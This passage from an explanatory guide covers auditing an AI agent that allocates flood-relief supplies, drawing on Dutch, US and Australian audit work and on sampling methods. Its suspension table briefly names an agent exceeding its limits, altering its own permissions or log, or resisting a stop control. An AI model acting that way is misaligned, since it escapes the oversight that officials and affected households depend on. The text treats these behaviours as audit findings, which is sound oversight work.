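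An auditor can check the agent's explanation by changing one input and rerunning the decision. Suppose the agent writes that D got few kits because its road is slow. The auditor loads the saved data, gives D a road as fast as A's and reruns the plan. D's share rises only to about 630 kits, so the road explains very little. When she instead corrects D's household count to 3,000, D's share rises to 1,500, even though the trucks then have time to serve only half of each district's households rather than 60%. As in the simulations, she should repeat each run several times. She also needs the model version that was running that night, so the contract should require the supplier to keep it available.

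The authority can still store the agent's explanation, labelled as the agent's own. If the explanation turns out to be wrong, the authority learns something useful about the agent.

### Personal data in the trail

An audit trail for household grants can contain addresses, injuries, bank details and immigration papers. Jenkins and colleagues describe a paradox in which the logging that makes an agent accountable can become surveillance of the people it serves. They suggest layered records, role-based access, and retention rules that separate routine data from evidence. They would judge a design by whether each group can answer the questions it is entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal information.

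| Reader | Can see | Can't see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public | Household counts, kits and delivery times for each district | Addresses and the locations of confidential shelters |
| Applicant | Her own file and who opened it | Other people's files |
| Duty officer | Open requests, with addresses | Bank details and closed files |
| Auditor | Every entry, with a code in place of each name | The list linking codes to names, unless she records why she needs it |

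Replacing names with codes gives limited protection, because a neighbour could easily recognise a family of nine on Mill Lane with a dialysis patient. Bulk deliveries are simpler, because the agent can move water between depots without knowing anyone's name.

Deleting all records quickly would protect privacy but destroy evidence that people may need much later. Some Robodebt claimants are still waiting for an individual assessment years after the scheme ended. The authority could delete routine location data after a few weeks but keep the records behind refusals, complaints and corrections until the time limit for legal claims has passed.

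### Four kinds of audit

A good trail is of little use if nobody independent reads it. Four kinds of auditor could, and their powers vary between countries.

| Audit | Access | Independence | Timing | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal audit | Usually everything, including drafts and staff | Reports to the agency head | Days or weeks | Recommends changes to the agency head |
| National audit office | Usually a legal right to documents and systems | Reports to parliament, not to ministers | Often many months | Publishes findings but usually can't order a remedy |
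| Independent technical audit | What the contract allows, or only public data | Depends on who chooses and pays the auditor | Weeks, once the data arrive | Little beyond the contract and publicity |
| Public inquiry | Often able to compel documents and witnesses | High, but the government usually decides whether to hold one and what it covers | Often years | Makes public findings and refers people for investigation |

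Internal audit is the only form of review likely to report before the next flood, so the authority should use it for the urgent checks. It is a poor way to judge the agency head's decision to deploy the agent. The national audit office is better placed to do that, but it has to choose among many subjects. *Management of automated decision-making*, a page from the Australian National Audit Office, describes an audit that "would assess" how Services Australia manages automated decisions. The page cites the Robodebt royal commission, which reported in July 2023, more than three years after the scheme ended.

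Technical audits vary the most. According to the AI Now Institute, third-party audits have been carried out by journalists, independent researchers and others with no contract with the audited body. That body doesn't pay them, so it can't threaten to withhold a fee, but they may have to work without its logs. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that "algorithmic audit" has no settled meaning and can refer to a self-assessment, and that an inadequate audit can hide problems and make a bad system seem acceptable. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) also found few agreed practices or standards. It proposes a "criterion audit", modelled partly on financial auditing, in which an outside auditor checks an organisation against stated criteria. A relief authority that hires an auditor should publish the criteria and the full report so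 that residents know what the auditor checked.

The Australian National Audit Office examined how federal agencies administered $3.1 billion in disaster relief and recovery payments to states. It found that the agencies were largely effective and that they checked both risky claims and a random sample. But they had no targets for how long the checks should take, and one agency had listed the checks as a control against fraud even though they were not designed to detect it. The audit did not involve an algorithm, but relief officials could make the same mistake as that agency if they treat a check of an AI agent's arithmetic as proof that aid reached the right people.

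### Guidance from audit offices

GAO, the US federal auditor, published an accountability framework for AI in 2021. It has four parts and gives questions for managers and procedures for auditors under each practice. The examples in the last column apply the framework to the four districts.

| Part | What the auditor examines | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governance | Goals, roles, legal compliance and risk management | Who approved equal shares, and under what power? |
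| Data | Sources, reliability and bias | Who checked D's household count? |
| Performance | Results of each component and of the whole system, including human supervision | Did accurate flood maps lead to a fair share for D? |
| Monitoring | Changes in performance over time, traceability and continued need | Did accuracy fall after the supplier's last update? |

Distinguishing components from the whole system is especially useful when auditing an agent. The damage map, route planner and stock register could all work correctly while D gets 600 kits instead of 1,500, because the count that connects them is wrong.

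The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom first published their joint guidance, *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, in 2020. It covers a model's project plan, data, development and daily use. It warns that developers tend to concentrate on numerical performance and may neglect legal compliance, transparency and fairness. It also warns that agencies that rely on consultants or ready-made products may not understand the systems they run. To use the guidance, an audit office needs people who can read code and test a model themselves, and it may have to hire or borrow them first.

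Both documents are older than the current generation of agents. An auditor can apply the joint guidance fairly directly to a damage classifier, because she can compare its output with inspected houses. She has no similar set of correct answers for 400 proposals made in one night, so she has to follow the audit trail and check each step against the agent's permissions.

### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

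*Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms* describes the framework that the Netherlands Court of Audit, the Dutch national audit office, published in January 2021, when audit offices had few guidelines for this work. The court then applied the framework to nine systems that government bodies use and found that three met all the basic requirements (*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*, 2022).

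The full report, which the court published under its Dutch name as the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), sets out 12 main elements under four headings:

- **Governance:** tasks and responsibilities, risk assessment, control of outsourced work, and monitoring.
- **Model and data:** bias in the model and bias in the data.
- **Privacy:** an assessment of data-protection risks, collecting no more data than necessary, and a privacy policy.
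- **IT management:** access, changes to the software (including logs of them), and backups.

The court also linked these to ethical principles such as fairness and respect for human autonomy. It scored the risk that remained after each organisation's safeguards, and a system failed if the remaining risk was high on even one main element. Excellent privacy protection therefore could not make up for having no control over who edited the system's code. Canada's impact questionnaire, by contrast, adds up its scores.

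| Organisation | What the software does | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driver testing office | Helps decide who is medically fit to drive | Met the requirements |
| Judicial collection agency | Matches traffic fines to addresses | Met the requirements |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Alerts municipalities to benefit payments they should check | Met the requirements |
| Enterprise agency | Assesses claims for COVID-19 business support | Weak IT management |
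| Tax authority's benefits department | Assesses claims for housing benefit | Weak IT management |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses claims for state pensions | Weak IT management |
| Police | Predicts where and when crime is likely | Several failures |
| Migration directorate | Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Several failures |
| Identity data office | Checks the quality of passport photos | Several failures |

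The business support scheme is the closest to disaster relief. Its software compared each claim with other government data, such as tax returns. It approved low-risk claims automatically, and the money arrived within five days. An official examined the others, and the software never refused anyone by itself. But the enterprise agency couldn't adequately show that only the right staff could access or change the algorithm. It also hadn't analysed the differences between what businesses claimed and what they received, so nobody could tell whether the awards and refusals were correct.

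The identity data office's outsourcing contract had no clear terms about the algorithm, so the office didn't know which variables the software used and couldn't check whether it wrongly rejected photos of people from some groups more often than others.

To detect whether people have disappeared from a process, an organisation has to compare what went into the software with what came out. The Algemene Rekenkamer found that organisations did not always do this, and often took the absence of error messages as a sign that everything worked. A relief agent that drops 40 of 1,000 requests during a lost connection might not produce an error message either. Staff would notice only if they compared the 1,000 requests received with the 960 decisions.

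The court chose systems it expected to be high-risk, so the six failures are weak evidence about government software in general. None of the nine systems was both technically complex and able to make decisions automatically. An AI agent that allocates relief would be both, so it would probably be harder to audit than any of them.

### What happened after the Dutch audit

The responsible state secretary asked ministries to have their own technology and privacy officers judge whether the six systems could stay in use. They considered the risks sufficiently controlled for the time being, and she accepted this. Some of the organisations disputed the findings. In *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying and wanted the responsible minister to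 intervene. The court could publish that opinion but left the decision to the government.

The Netherlands Court of Audit has continued to examine algorithms, with three in each annual audit, according to a letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). In the court's broader survey, *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 organisations reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, and didn't know whether 35% of those in use performed as expected.

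The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, an audit of the justice ministry's work in 2025, examined the police's iTrechter software against 48 risks. iTrechter searches roadside-camera data for patterns linked to crime. The police controlled most of the risks fully or partly. Prosecutors approve each search profile, and no profile may run for more than a year. But the police had not carried out a legally required data-protection assessment, which had also been missing for their crime-prediction system in 2022. The audited team did not track what its alerts led to, so it couldn't say how many were useful.

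None of this work retests the original nine systems, so it doesn't show whether the six organisations fixed their faults. But DutchNews' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reports that the Dutch data protection authority saw "very little" change since the parliamentary inquiry into the childcare benefits scandal. An audit report therefore needs a date for checking the repairs, especially if oversight tends to lapse after approval, as the German officials mentioned earlier said it did.

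### Sample each district separately

Suppose an auditor examines the 7,800 water kits. She treats each kit as one decision, picks 300 at random and finds no errors. By the formula used earlier for simulated floods, the highest error rate p that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = about 1%

She can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the decisions were wrong. But D received only 600 of the 7,800 kits, so only about 23 of the 300 decisions she checked concern D. With no errors in those 23, the upper limit on D's error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/23), or about 12%. As many as 73 of D's 600 kits could have been wrongly allocated.

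She can do much better with the same amount of work by checking 75 decisions in each district.

| District | Kits | Decisions in a random 300 | Upper limit if all are correct | Upper limit with 75 decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3,600 | 138 | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| B | 2,400 | 92 | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| C | 1,200 | 46 | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| D | 600 | 23 | 12.2% | 3.9% |

The drawback is a weaker result for the operation as a whole. If all the errors were in A, the overall error rate could now be as high as 1.8% instead of 1%. This is usually worth accepting, because auditors most need to check the districts that receive the least, and a random sample of kits includes the fewest from those districts.

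These calculations assume that errors are independent, but they often aren't. If D's kits travelled in three loads of 200, one wrong address could affect all 200 kits in a load. The auditor should then examine all three loads, which takes less time than checking 75 separate kits and covers every delivery to the district.

### Households missing from the records

Even a perfect check of all 7,800 decisions would miss the main failure, which is that D never reported 2,000 households. Every kit sent to D could have gone to a listed household, in line with the published rule, and the unreported households have no requests, refusals or deliveries to sample.

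The auditor has to start from a list that the agent didn't use. She could pick 60 addresses at random in each district from a register made before the flood and ask whether anyone there received a kit. In district A, where 60% of households got one, she would expect about 36 positive answers, and in district D about 12. The 95% confidence intervals would then be roughly 47–71% for A and 12–32% for D. After a few days of visits, she could be confident that D did worse, which she could not learn from the recorded decisions, however many she checked.

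She can also estimate how many households are missing by comparing two lists. Suppose the authority's register for D contains 1,000 households, and a charity working separately helped 300, of which 100 are also in the register. The register then seems to cover a third of the households in need, so the total would be

1,000 × 300 ÷ 100 = 3,000

This works only if being on one list doesn't make a household more or less likely to be on the other. People who avoid all officials may be on neither list, which would make the estimate too low. The address register can also miss people who live in informal housing or have moved in with relatives. The auditor should therefore also visit shelters and clinics, and include anyone who complained about receiving nothing.

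### Public registers and what they omit

A public register lists the algorithms that government bodies use, and often describes their purpose, data and safeguards. Amsterdam has one for its municipal services. A resident of D could learn from such a register that an agent planned the water deliveries, which she needs to know before she can ask about the agent's role.

Registers are useful only if officials fill them in. The Netherlands Court of Audit found that the national register included 5% of the 433 AI systems. It also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk, because stricter duties apply to higher-risk systems.

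The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes FEMA, publishes an inventory of its AI uses and the safeguards for those that are high-impact under M-25-21. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), the January inventory listed 51 active uses as high-impact and 108 as not high-impact. Another 46 belonged to categories that the rules presume to be high-impact, but officials had decided they weren't. For most of these, DHS argued that the output only supported a decision and wasn't a principal basis for it. The same argument could exempt an agent that moves bulk water. It may be correct in some cases, but an outsider can't tell without seeing how staff use the output.

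DHS updated the inventory in July, about three months after the deadline for meeting the safeguards. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes several changes:

- Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers from high-impact, gave no reason and erased the safeguard entries it had previously completed.
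- Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a number-plate tool back to "pilot", although it had been in operation since September 2025, and removed its safeguard entries. Those entries had previously read only "in-progress". Limited pilots are exempt from the minimum safeguards.
- ICE listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as deployed, with a starting date a year earlier.
- The Coast Guard retired a high-impact tool for finding people in distress in the water. The previous inventory had called it a pilot, although it had been operational since September 2024.

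Some changes were improvements. The Transportation Security Administration raised a screening tool's classification to high-impact, and DHS gave a written reason for downgrading a visa database. When an entry is erased, the public can no longer check whether staff use the safeguard, though the erasure doesn't prove that they stopped.

Neither article mentions a FEMA system, so they can't show whether FEMA's entries are complete or whether any changed. An auditor of American disaster relief would have to compare each FEMA entry in the January and July inventories. The auditor would also need FEMA's contracts and software accounts, because an unregistered system won't appear in either version. GAO had earlier found that most agencies' inventories were incomplete or inaccurate.

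A relief authority can avoid some of these problems by keeping every earlier version of its register public. If officials downgrade, retire or remove a system, the old entry should remain, with the date, the reason and the name of the office that decided.

### Audit the operation after the disaster

The order of the work matters, because some evidence disappears quickly and some households may still need water.

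1. On the first day, copy the logs, maps, messages and model version, including those that suppliers hold, and stop all routine deletion.
2. Visit addresses, shelters and clinics in every district while people remember what they received. Report unmet needs to the incident commander immediately.
3. Count the supplies. If 9,000 kits were in the depots and 7,800 left, 1,200 should remain.
4. Compare the requests that came in with the decisions that came out, to find anyone who dropped out of the process.
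5. Check whether each action was within the agent's legal authority and written limits.
6. Recalculate the plan from the recorded data, then from the corrected data. The first result shows whether the agent followed the rule, and the second shows what the bad data cost each district.
7. Sample decisions separately in each district, and interview the staff who supervised them.
8. Publish the findings, correct similar cases and set a date to check the repairs.

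Internal auditors can complete the first four steps within about a week. The national audit office can repeat some of them and take on the later steps, including reviewing the decision to deploy the agent. If the first audit finds evidence that officials misled anyone, a body that can compel witnesses to testify should take over.

The authority should decide before the flood which findings will require suspending the agent. Otherwise the people who approved the agent will have to decide under pressure whether a failure is serious enough to suspend it.

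| Finding | What to suspend |
| --- | --- |
| No law or written permission covers an action | That kind of action |
| Nobody can reconstruct why the agent took an action | That kind of action |
| One district received far less than the rule requires, and nobody knows why | All allocation between districts |
| The agent exceeded a limit or changed its own permissions or log | Everything |
| The stop control failed to hold the trucks | Everything |
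| The supplier changed the model without approval | Everything, until staff have repeated the tests |

The agency head should order the suspension, because a national audit office usually can't. She should lift it only after someone outside the project team has confirmed the repair.

Suspending software also creates more work for staff. The Dutch tax authority's benefits department stopped using a risk model in July 2020 because it did not meet data-protection law. The regulator also found its use of nationality discriminatory. Stopping the model was right, but it had selected the claims most likely to contain errors, and the Algemene Rekenkamer notes that the department needs more people to check claims without it. A relief authority that suspends its agent during a flood will likewise need extra staff immediately, so the roster should name people who have recently practised allocating supplies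 by hand.
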